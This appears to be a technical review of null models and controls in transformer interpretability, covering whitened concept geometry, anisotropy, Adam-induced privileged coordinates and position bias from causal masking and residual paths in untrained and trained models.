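Orthogonality between two concept vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concepts independently, because their cosine should also be near zero if the vectors have nothing to do with the concepts. A cosine of 0.2 is nine standard deviations from zero and needs an explanation, but the explanation may simply be an offset that all the vectors share.

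Real vectors vary more along some directions than others, which makes chance cosines larger. For vectors with a mean of zero and variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ along their principal components, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

This is 0.1 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions and is zero in the rest. It reaches its minimum, $1/\sqrt{n}$, when all the variances are equal. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes them equal, so a researcher who whitens vectors before measuring angles should expect more angles near 90° for that reason alone.

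### Hierarchies as right angles

Whitening is central to a dispute about how language models represent categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of the model, where each token's score is the dot product of the final activation $\lambda(x)$ and the token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. Multiplying all the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix $A$, and the final activation by the inverse transpose of $A$, leaves every score unchanged. The model's predictions therefore do not determine the angles between unembedding vectors, so the analyst has to choose coordinates on other grounds.

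Park and colleagues chose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are perpendicular. They estimated these coordinates by whitening the vocabulary:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right).$$

They then required that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". Adding a vector $v$ changes the log odds of two tokens by $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$, so the animal vector must have the same dot product with every animal word. Its dot product with every other word must also be the same, and a suitable choice of origin sets that value to zero.

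These conditions imply that, if such vectors exist, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a step perpendicular to it, so the mammal and animal vectors are not themselves perpendicular. The vectors for sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope. For natural categories, this polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested its theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. The paper estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which here is close to averaging the whitened vectors of the category's words. The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between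 the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as the theory predicts.

### The same shapes from nonsense categories

Critics reran the published code on examples from an early version and found the same right angles and simplices in five made-up categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. The shapes also appeared when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with an untrained random one.

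A toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions shows why. Whitening can make the six vectors perpendicular and equal in length, whatever they were before. (Subtracting the mean first, as Park and colleagues do, tilts them slightly apart, but the relations below still hold.) Now invent two categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". With the average of a category's tokens as its vector, and each token vector of length one,

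$$v_{\text{blegg}} \cdot v_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c)\cdot a = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad v_{\text{blegg}} \cdot v_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 3 = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The two are equal, so the blegg vector is perpendicular to the difference between blegg and lant. The blegg vector and the difference between blegg and rube are also both perpendicular to the difference between lant and nant. Park and colleagues predict these relations for animals, mammals and birds, and here they hold for any nested grouping of the letters.

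Gemma has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. After whitening, most pairs are nearly perpendicular, so the relations hold approximately for invented categories.

Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of category vectors will almost certainly form a simplex, and another category's vector will almost certainly lie outside it.

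The critics also tested emotions and found that words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis. They had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. But the theory predicts zero for any word outside the category, so this result is a weaker objection than the nonsense categories, for which the method produced the predicted geometry even though there was no concept to represent.

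### Controls in the published version

The final version of Park and colleagues' paper (ICLR 2025) includes several controls for high-dimensional geometry, some more informative than others.

The most convincing test uses held-out words. The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaling the result so that the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, held-out members scored about 0.

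The held-out words are essential here because even a nonsense category gets a perfect score on the words that define it. Suppose a category has $N$ words with perpendicular vectors of squared length $d$. Their average has squared length $d/N$, and its dot product with each word is also $d/N$, so each word gets a scaled projection of exactly 1. A held-out word has a projection near zero unless the category's members have something in common.

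Sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, provide similar evidence. Their vectors were similar in the trained model, as they should be if both contain the animal vector. With shuffled vectors, siblings were nearly perpendicular, and only categories that shared words remained similar. Both results show that the unembedding vectors reflect the categories' meaning.

The controls for perpendicularity are weaker. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. They took this as a sign that the original result was not just a by-product of high dimension, but random vectors would behave the same way. If $c$ and $p$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about $-0.71$, because $c-p$ contains $-p$. The control shows that perpendicularity requires the child to be related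 to the parent, and sharing words is enough of a relation.

Shuffling the vectors tests this. When every category used all of its words, the step from parent to child was perpendicular to the parent even after shuffling. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the nesting of the word lists could explain this perpendicularity, and an appendix gives a general version of the blegg calculation. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's sample. The cosines between the steps and the parents stayed near zero for the original vectors but moved to about $-0.2$ for the shuffled ones.

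The value of $-0.2$ follows from the sampling. If the shuffled vectors are perpendicular and the parent has $N$ words, the parent's average now has squared length $d/(0.7N)$, while its dot product with the child's average is still about $d/N$, so the two no longer cancel. For a child with a third to a half of the parent's words, the cosine is between $-0.19$ and $-0.24$. Real category members share a common component, so the choice of words affects their average much less.

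This control therefore separates meaningful categories from shuffled ones, but mostly because meaningful categories have a stable average. Its support for exact perpendicularity is less clear. If the children cover the parent, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages, so the weighted steps from parent to child sum to zero whatever the geometry. The theory makes the stronger prediction that each step is perpendicular on its own, so the relevant evidence is how close the individual cosines are to zero.

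Park and colleagues also intervened by adding the normalised vector that points from plant to animal. This changed the log odds of animal words against plant words by $5.13 \pm 1.17$ and those of reptile words against mammal words by $-0.06 \pm 1.22$. At the last layer, the change is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two token vectors, so the experiment measures the same geometry again. Park and colleagues estimated the added vector from all the words, holding none out. Random whitened vectors with 100 words per category would give a change of about 6.4 for the first comparison and $0 \pm 1.4$ for the second, so the reported changes need a shuffled comparison before they can count as evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

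The polytope plots also lack a shuffled comparison, so the objection to the simplices remains unanswered. The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. They think whitening reveals the meaningful geometry, but we cannot test this using the model's predictions, which are the same in either set of coordinates. Their method applies only to the final layer, and they describe the geometry of the internal layers as an open problem.

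### Activations that point the same way

The activations inside a transformer often break the rule of near-orthogonality in the other direction. Vectors for unrelated tokens can have a high average cosine, a tendency known as anisotropy. A common offset is enough to cause it. If every activation is the sum of a shared vector $m$ and an individual part $e$ in a random direction, the expected cosine between two activations is about

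$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2}.$$

An offset half as long as the individual part gives a cosine of 0.2, and one of equal length gives 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between two sentences is no evidence that their meanings are similar if random pairs of sentences have the same cosine.

An established explanation attributes the offset to rare tokens. During training, the loss function keeps pushing their embeddings in the same direction, and the whole representation drifts. Earlier work found that subtracting the average vector made the embeddings nearly isotropic, meaning spread almost evenly over all directions.

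Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-word explanation on models without a vocabulary of rare words. They measured the average cosine between random pairs of activations in models that read characters or bytes, and every model was anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that used only characters or bytes for input and output seemed more anisotropic than the others. In three speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Rare words therefore cannot be the only cause of anisotropy.

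Their evidence that the architecture contributes comes from a single untrained block with BERT's initialisation. They fed it random embeddings, added a common offset of varying length, and compared the average cosine similarity before and after the block. The output was slightly more anisotropic than the input at every offset length, including zero, and a deep network could compound this increase.

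The word "inherent" in the title is too strong for the paper's own results. Among the image transformers, MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine at every layer, so a transformer can be trained to perform well without much anisotropy. Most convolutional image networks were also isotropic, which is consistent with attention contributing to anisotropy, but these networks differ from transformers in many other ways. A shared offset doesn't explain every case of anisotropy. In HuBERT and one version of Whisper, both speech models, the length of the average vector did not correlate with anisotropy across layers.

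Godey and colleagues suggest that models learn to use the drift during training. In the untrained block, a larger offset concentrated attention more on particular tokens. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, attention also became more concentrated during training, while the average query and the average key became aligned. They pointed in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Because these changes occurred together, the drift may help the model concentrate its attention or may result from that concentration.

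### Contraction towards a random direction

The untrained block in that experiment contained both attention and an MLP. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, tested the two separately in random-weight 12-layer networks. They fed in sequences of random vectors and compared the final activation at the last position across sequences. The average cosine similarity was about 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with MLPs alone and 0.46 with both. So at initialisation, the MLP starts the contraction across sequences and attention amplifies it.

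The cause is the nonlinear function in the MLP. ReLU, the simplest example, sets negative numbers to zero, so its outputs are all zero or positive and have a positive average. For an input with a standard normal distribution, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared output is $1/2$. Two unrelated inputs therefore produce vectors with an expected cosine of

$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

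The next random matrix rotates this shared positive part into a direction of the residual stream that depends on the random seed. Li and colleagues prove that repeating the step, without residual connections or normalisation, brings the cosine ever closer to 1. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the cosine stays at zero.

Attention with random weights spreads almost evenly over the visible tokens, so it acts much like an average. Averaging over $T$ tokens preserves the shared part and shrinks the individual parts, which turns a cosine of $1/\pi$ into

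$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}.$$

For 128 tokens this is 0.98, which is what Li and colleagues measured in a simplified two-block network. When they replaced the attention with a second MLP, the cosine rose only to 0.49.

Normalisation affects how strong this effect is. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is nearly straight, and so nearly symmetric, close to zero. Without layer normalisation, the inputs to GELU had a standard deviation of about 0.011 and stayed within that range. With it, the standard deviation was about 0.55, enough to reach the asymmetric part of the curve. Layer normalisation, which researchers usually treat as mere rescaling, therefore helps give the activations a common direction.

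The common direction also affects the output, because some token's unembedding vector happens to align with it most closely. Li and colleagues fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded the most likely next token. In a small GPT-2, the most often predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a uniform random draw. The table gives the most often predicted token's share of predictions for different seeds and sequence lengths.

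| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
| LLaMA-2, 12 layers | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| LLaMA-2, 12 layers | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

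The LLaMA-2 figures hardly support Li and colleagues' description of the preference as robust across architectures. With 10,000 sequences and about 50,000 possible tokens, the most frequent token would reach about 0.04% by chance. A likely reason for the difference is that LLaMA's MLP multiplies the output of its nonlinear function by a second random projection, which is negative as often as positive and so cancels most of the shared part.

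The favourite token depended on the seed, even though all models of a given design had the same embeddings. In the larger GPT-2, one seed favoured the same token at all three lengths and the other seed favoured a different one. Across 100 random models, the token that best matched the common direction was the favourite 76% of the time. A random-weight network can therefore favour particular tokens strongly and consistently because of its seed, and researchers who use only one seed as a control may mistake this for a property of the architecture.

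Traces of the initial direction survive training. Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models on about 10 billion tokens of web text and compared their responses to random input with those of untrained models, using the coordinates where both models had the highest average response. Each trained model correlated significantly with its own initial state (p < 0.003 for all four seeds), while comparisons between different seeds were not significant at the paper's threshold of 0.01. The correlations were small, but a pattern found in a trained model and not in a newly initialised one may still come from the trained model's own starting weights, so those weights are the better control when they are available.

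### Token frequency and the path of training

Training is also a source of anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) connect anisotropy to how token embeddings move during training. They followed each token's embedding across checkpoints after the initial phase and measured its average distance from its own mean position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of generative models, frequent tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about $-0.5$ between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was about $-0.2$ for the smaller model and $+0.1$ for the larger one. They interpret EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, citing the minimum and maximum distances in the larger model, but that model's correlation for average distance has the opposite sign.

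Their theory treats embeddings as samples from a curved surface. If $r$ is the distance between two nearby points along the surface and $t$ the straight-line distance, then

$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}\kappa r^4,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature in that direction. The second term shrinks much faster than the first as the points get closer. Samples that stay near one point therefore reveal little of the curvature, just as a small patch of the Earth looks flat. If frequent tokens dominate the data and barely move, the model mostly encounters the flat directions along the surface, called tangent directions, and training strengthens those.

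To test this, Bernas and colleagues estimated tangent directions from activations during training and compared them with the gradients that update the model. Gradients were unusually large along the tangent directions, which accounted for much more of the gradients' anisotropy than the same number of directions perpendicular to the surface. The comparison needs equal numbers of directions because a larger subspace captures more of any vector, but it does not control for how much the activations vary along each direction. Some of the tangent directions' advantage may therefore come from choosing directions in which the activations were already large.

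This account is compatible with contraction at initialisation. An untrained network can start with a common direction, and training can strengthen it, weaken it or add others. We cannot tell from the average cosine alone which process produced it.

### Coordinates that stand out

Trained transformers favour particular coordinates of the residual stream, though we would not expect this from the architecture alone. A feature in an arbitrary direction should spread over all $n$ coordinates, with a component of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along each.

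Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates at some point produced an outlier, which they defined as a value above 6 in magnitude. They also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values divided by the square of their average square. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a vector in a random direction are nearly normally distributed, so a kurtosis well above 3 suggests that the axes are special. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

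Elhage and colleagues tested whether layer normalisation causes the extreme activations, because it subtracts the mean over the coordinates and scales each coordinate separately. They trained a model with a version that does neither. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible explanation was that computers store activations with limited precision, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might reduce rounding errors. Elhage and colleagues rotated the whole trained model at random, and its loss barely changed. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed about as well as the original, although their residual streams had no special coordinates. If models needed special coordinates to avoid rounding errors,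 the rotations should have harmed performance.

When all layers of a rotated model used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. When each layer had its own rotation, only a slight effect remained. The special coordinates therefore seem to arise where the weights are stored, and mainly when the layers share the same axes.

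This left Adam as the remaining candidate. Adam scales each parameter separately, so the path of training depends on the axes. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such dependence, but Elhage and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, using either Adam or SGD with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near zero throughout, although the model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the special coordinates in that model, but the experiment does not test whether Adam is the only cause in much larger models.

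An SGD-trained model is also a useful null model for claims about single coordinates because, unlike a random-weight network, it has learned the task. For large models, where SGD would take too long, training with rotated coordinates serves a similar purpose. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models had no special coordinates in the residual stream but predicted text as well as the original model, so good predictions do not depend on special coordinates there.

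## Position effects of causal masking and residual paths before training

A decoder, the type of transformer that generates text from left to right, is more sensitive to some positions in the text than others even before training. Its causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output than late ones, and its residual connections give the last token a direct route. Trained language models also tend to be most sensitive to the beginning and end of a text, so researchers have asked how much of that tendency the architecture explains.

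### Averages of averages

At the start of training, a decoder's query and key matrices hold small random numbers, so the attention scores are close to zero and the softmax turns them into nearly equal weights. The token at position $i$ can attend only to itself and the $i-1$ tokens before it, so each of these gets a weight of about $1/i$.

With one such layer, every token has the same influence on the last position. With two layers, the early tokens gain an advantage. Take a text of four tokens and ignore everything except attention. After the first layer, position 1 still holds only token 1. Position 2 holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, position 3 holds a third of each of the first three tokens, and position 4 holds a quarter of each token. In the second layer, position 4 averages these four mixtures. Token 1 is in all of them, so its share is

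$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

Token 2 is missing from the first mixture and gets 13/48, and token 3 gets 7/48. Token 4 appears only in the last mixture and gets 3/48.

Residual connections increase the last token's share of the final vector at its own position. If each of the two layers keeps half of the existing vector and takes the other half from attention, a quarter of the final vector at position 4 skips attention in both layers and consists only of token 4. Half goes through attention once, and the remaining quarter goes through twice. Adding these parts gives the last row of the table.

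| Influence on position 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with residual paths | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last row is a U-shape, although the network has learned nothing. Its lowest point is the token just before the last one.

### Formulas for deeper networks

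Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to any number of layers and tokens. Let $M$ be the matrix of uniform attention weights, with $M_{i,j}=1/i$ for $j\le i$ and zero elsewhere. After $H$ layers of attention alone, the influence of token $j$ on the last of $L$ positions is the entry of $M^H$ in row $L$ and column $j$, which works out as

$$\sum_{m=j}^{L}\frac{(-1)^{m-j}}{m^H}\binom{L-1}{m-1}\binom{m-1}{j-1}.$$

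For long texts, it is simpler to use the relative position $x=j/L$. The influence per unit of length then approaches

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, every position has the same influence on the last token. With more layers, influence grows without limit towards the start of the text. Tracing the influence backwards from the last token shows why. At each layer, the trace jumps to a random position between the start and its current position, which typically divides its distance from the start by about $e$. After 24 layers the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 26 billion, so in any realistic text the trace ends at the first token.

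With residual paths, each layer applies $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is the weight on attention. The influence becomes

$$(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}.$$

Here $r$ counts the layers in which the influence travels through attention, and $\delta$ is a spike at the last token from the path that skips attention in every layer.

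Chowdhury calls the middle of the text a dead zone, where influence is about $1/(H-1)!$. That estimate fits the formula without residual paths. With 24 layers, influence at the midpoint is about $10^{-26}$ under attention alone but about $10^{-4}$ with residual paths at $\alpha=1/2$. In a text of 2,048 tokens with these residual paths, the midpoint token has nearly as much influence as the last token and about 80 times as much as the second-to-last. Influence falls from the first token to the second-to-last and then jumps at the last, so the weakest positions are near the end of the text, not in the middle.

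The derivation simplifies by treating attention as exactly uniform, which is true in the limit of very wide queries and keys. It ignores that changing a token also changes the attention weights, an effect that vanishes in the same limit. It also leaves out normalisation and the MLPs, because they act on each position separately.

Finally, it replaces the value and output matrices with a single number. In a random network, these matrices turn the contributions from different paths in unrelated directions, so the length of their sum is closer to the square root of the sum of their squared lengths than to the sum of their lengths. The simplification therefore changes the exact values but preserves the fall and the final jump.

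### Tests on untrained and pretrained models

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, using random weights and 2,048-token texts. The test measured the gradient of the output with respect to each input embedding, just as the simplest saliency maps use the gradient with respect to each pixel. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) also showed the U-shape with random weights.

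The rank correlation mostly confirms the decline in influence from the start, because the predicted influence decreases over all but one of the 2,048 positions and a single token has almost no effect on a rank correlation. The evidence for the rise at the end is the spike in the measured profiles.

Qwen2 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention score between them depends on their distance. Other researchers had often attributed models' neglect of the middle of a text to RoPE. In an untrained model, a query is equally likely to point in any direction, and rotating it does not change that, so the expected attention weights stay uniform. When Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained Qwen2, the profile barely changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.99). This argument does not cover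 GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, but its profile was similar. RoPE could still matter after training, once queries and keys have learned to point in particular directions.

The pretrained Qwen2 was also most sensitive to the two ends of the text. Averaged over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset, the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest was about 1,000, compared with about 100 for the random model. The pretrained profile also had narrow spikes that the random one lacked.

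To find out what caused the spikes, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, so that the subject changed at the same positions in every sequence. The pretrained model's spikes appeared at these boundaries, while the random model's profile stayed smooth. Both models had the same architecture and processed the same text, so the response to boundaries must come from training.

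The comparison is weaker evidence about the origin of the pretrained model's U-shape. Chowdhury concludes that training leaves the architectural baseline in place, but two profiles can have a similar shape for different reasons. In the pretrained model, high influence extends over the last 10–15% of the tokens, whereas uniform attention with residual paths would produce a spike at a single token. Trained attention is also far from uniform, so the formula no longer describes how influence spreads.

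The profile can also depend on which output is used to compute the gradient. To save computation, Chowdhury took the gradient of the sum of all the vocabulary scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes this sum but leaves the prediction after softmax unchanged. In a random network, almost any combination of scores should give the same profile, but this may not be true in a trained network.

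Chowdhury also trained a new Qwen2 for 100 steps and found that the valley deepened relative to the last token. The training set had only 50 documents, so the experiment cannot show what full pretraining does. Chowdhury's explanation is that weak gradients from the middle of the text slow learning there. However, a language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so each token in the middle is also the most recent one for some prediction, and the weights are shared across positions. Slow learning would therefore mainly affect the use of distant information.

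### Collapse onto the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already shown, without assuming uniform attention, that greater depth biases transformers towards the start of a text. They treat the causal mask as a directed graph, with arrows from each token to itself and all later tokens, and follow the paths through it. Lee (2025) reviews such work in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* and describes early tokens as having a longer runway, because more positions can process and pass on their information.

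Their theorem applies to trained attention as well as random attention, as long as the query and key matrices and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. Softmax weights are always positive, so every position sends at least some small share $\varepsilon$ of its attention to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so influence traced back to it never leaves. The share of any later token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most

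$$C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

for some constant $C$, and with enough layers the first token has all the influence. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this collapse but does not prevent it.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract the causal mask's bias towards early tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that influence then peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens before the current token, where $t$ is the number of layers. For $m=0.8$, the peak is about 10 tokens back with 12 layers and 20 with 24, so adding layers still shifts influence towards the start.

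The theorem leaves out residual connections, and pretrained models with dozens of layers do not collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual path with a separate weight $\lambda_t$ for attention in each layer:

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information between positions. Under similar boundedness conditions, they prove that influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the weights $\lambda_t$ grows without limit as layers are added, and does not collapse if the sum stays finite. Chowdhury's constant $\alpha$ therefore also leads to collapse in a deep enough network, since the spike at the last token shrinks as $(1-\alpha)^H$.

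Real models have a fixed number of layers, so the size of the sum matters most. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate each $\lambda_t$ from the lengths of the residual stream and the attention update. If the update is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, their formula gives a weight of about 0.05. Over 36 layers, influence would then pass through attention about twice on average. With a fixed weight of one half, it would pass through 18 times on average, enough to bring most of the influence to the start of the sequence.

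They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten pretrained models on three collections of text. They measured influence by the gradient of the predicted token's probability, which avoids the problem with summed scores. They scored the mismatch by how far influence would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The average mismatch was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed weight of one half and 0.09 for the measured weights. The ranking stayed the same when they replaced each input embedding with zeros and measured the change in the predicted token's score.

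### The objection about trained coefficients

Chowdhury objected to an earlier version of this theory because its mixing weights came from pretrained models. If training set those weights, calling the resulting profile an architectural prior is partly circular. Herasimchyk and colleagues stress that they estimated the weights without using the influence profiles. This rules out a different problem, fitting the prediction to its target, but the weights may still be a product of training.

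The objection is weaker for the five ALiBi models, for which the researchers set all content-dependent scores to zero, leaving only the mask, the fixed distance penalty and one measured weight per layer. For the five RoPE models, they averaged each model's actual attention contributions over many texts, which includes much more of what the model learned. On web text, the average mismatch was 0.09 for the ALiBi models and 0.11 for the RoPE models, so the prediction did not depend on the extra learned information. Measuring the mixing weights in randomly initialized versions of the same models would show how much training changes them.

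An intervention supports the claim that these weights affect the profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six pretrained models. Their theory predicts that weaker attention shifts influence from the first tokens to the last ones, and that stronger attention does the opposite. All 24 measured changes had the predicted sign, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because scaling one layer's output also alters attention in later layers.

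Causal masking and residual paths are not enough to guarantee a U-shape. In a three-token example from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the last token attends mostly to the middle token, which attends mostly to itself. The middle token has 84% of the influence, even with residual paths included. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion for an idealised network with continuous depth, where high influence at both ends requires further conditions. At initialisation, near-uniform attention combines with the mask and residual paths to produce the U-shape, but in a trained model the shape depends on what attention has learned.

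### Influence and retrieval accuracy

The phrase "lost in the middle" originally described a retrieval failure. In 2023, Nelson Liu and others published experiments in which language models answered questions using a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came near the beginning or end of the prompt and lower when it was in the middle.

Gradient influence measures the effect of a tiny change to one embedding, whereas retrieval requires the model to recognise the relevant document and use it. A random network has a U-shaped influence profile but cannot answer the questions. A trained model might retrieve a fact from the middle well by attending strongly to the few tokens that matter, even if the average token there has little influence. Chowdhury does not claim that the gradient directly measures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk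 and colleagues leave the connection between the two for future work.

The profiles also differ in the width of the rise at their right-hand end. For uniform attention with a continuous version of the residual path, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that influence falls until the second-to-last token and rises only at the last, unless the total attention weight is very large. The last document in a prompt may contain hundreds of tokens, so an advantage for one token cannot explain why models retrieve well from the whole document. That part of the effect requires position encodings, learned attention or both.

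Wu and colleagues measured retrieval in small attention-only networks. Each input contained eight labelled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks retrieved better from the start of the input. Accuracy was U-shaped across positions only in networks with position encodings, and only when the training data always put the match first or last. Networks with just a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last.

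This suggests that training data can determine whether a model neglects the middle. But the networks lacked other parts of a transformer, so architecture may still contribute in full-size models. A more direct test would be to change the strength of the attention updates, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and measure retrieval accuracy at each position.

### Position information without position encodings

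The causal mask also adds information about position to the activations. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found that even when a decoder receives no explicit information about word order, a single causal attention layer with random weights makes the vectors of nearby tokens more similar than those of distant ones.

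Uniform attention explains why. Position 15 averages the first 15 tokens and position 16 averages the same 15 plus one more. If the token vectors are equally long and at right angles, the cosine similarity between positions $i$ and $k$, with $i$ the earlier one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{i}{k}}.$$

The similarity is 0.97 for positions 15 and 16 but 0.5 for positions 4 and 16. The same formula applies to layers that share a residual stream, because each layer's vector also contains the sum of the earlier ones. Adding each token's own embedding back through the residual path lowers the similarities but preserves their order.

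To score the pattern, Zuo and colleagues took each token and compared pairs of tokens before it. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the closer token has the more similar vector, so 0.5 is expected by chance. The table gives results for six-layer models on strings of digits that the trained model had learned to reverse.

| Model | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
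| Random weights | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Random weights, ten times larger | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The pattern was absent when attention had no causal mask. It also mostly disappeared when the initial weights were ten times their usual size. Large weights produce large attention scores, so each position attends to a few tokens and neighbouring positions no longer average nearly the same set. Chowdhury's formulas assume uniform attention, and that assumption would fail for the same reason.

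Averaging also shortens the vectors at later positions, because unrelated vectors partly cancel. Other researchers had proposed that decoders track position through the resulting loss of variance. Li and colleagues' study of untrained transformers links a difference in variance between positions to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention whatever their content. In Zuo and colleagues' trained models, variance indicated order less reliably than the similarity between vectors did, and in the last layer of two models it was no better than chance.

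They then trained small neural networks as probes to predict a token's position. On untrained decoders, probes that received the token's vector did worst, while those that received only its cosine similarity to the last token's vector did well. A random decoder without position encodings therefore has position information in the relations between its activation vectors, but little in any fixed direction. Whether a probe finds this information depends on what it can compare.

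If a trained decoder's activations reveal token order, that is weak evidence that the model has learned a "position feature", because a random decoder with the same mask may reveal it as well or better. Models such as GPT-2 also add position vectors to the embeddings, so even a random network has direct information about position. A pattern the random version lacks, such as Qwen2's response to document boundaries, would be stronger evidence of learning.

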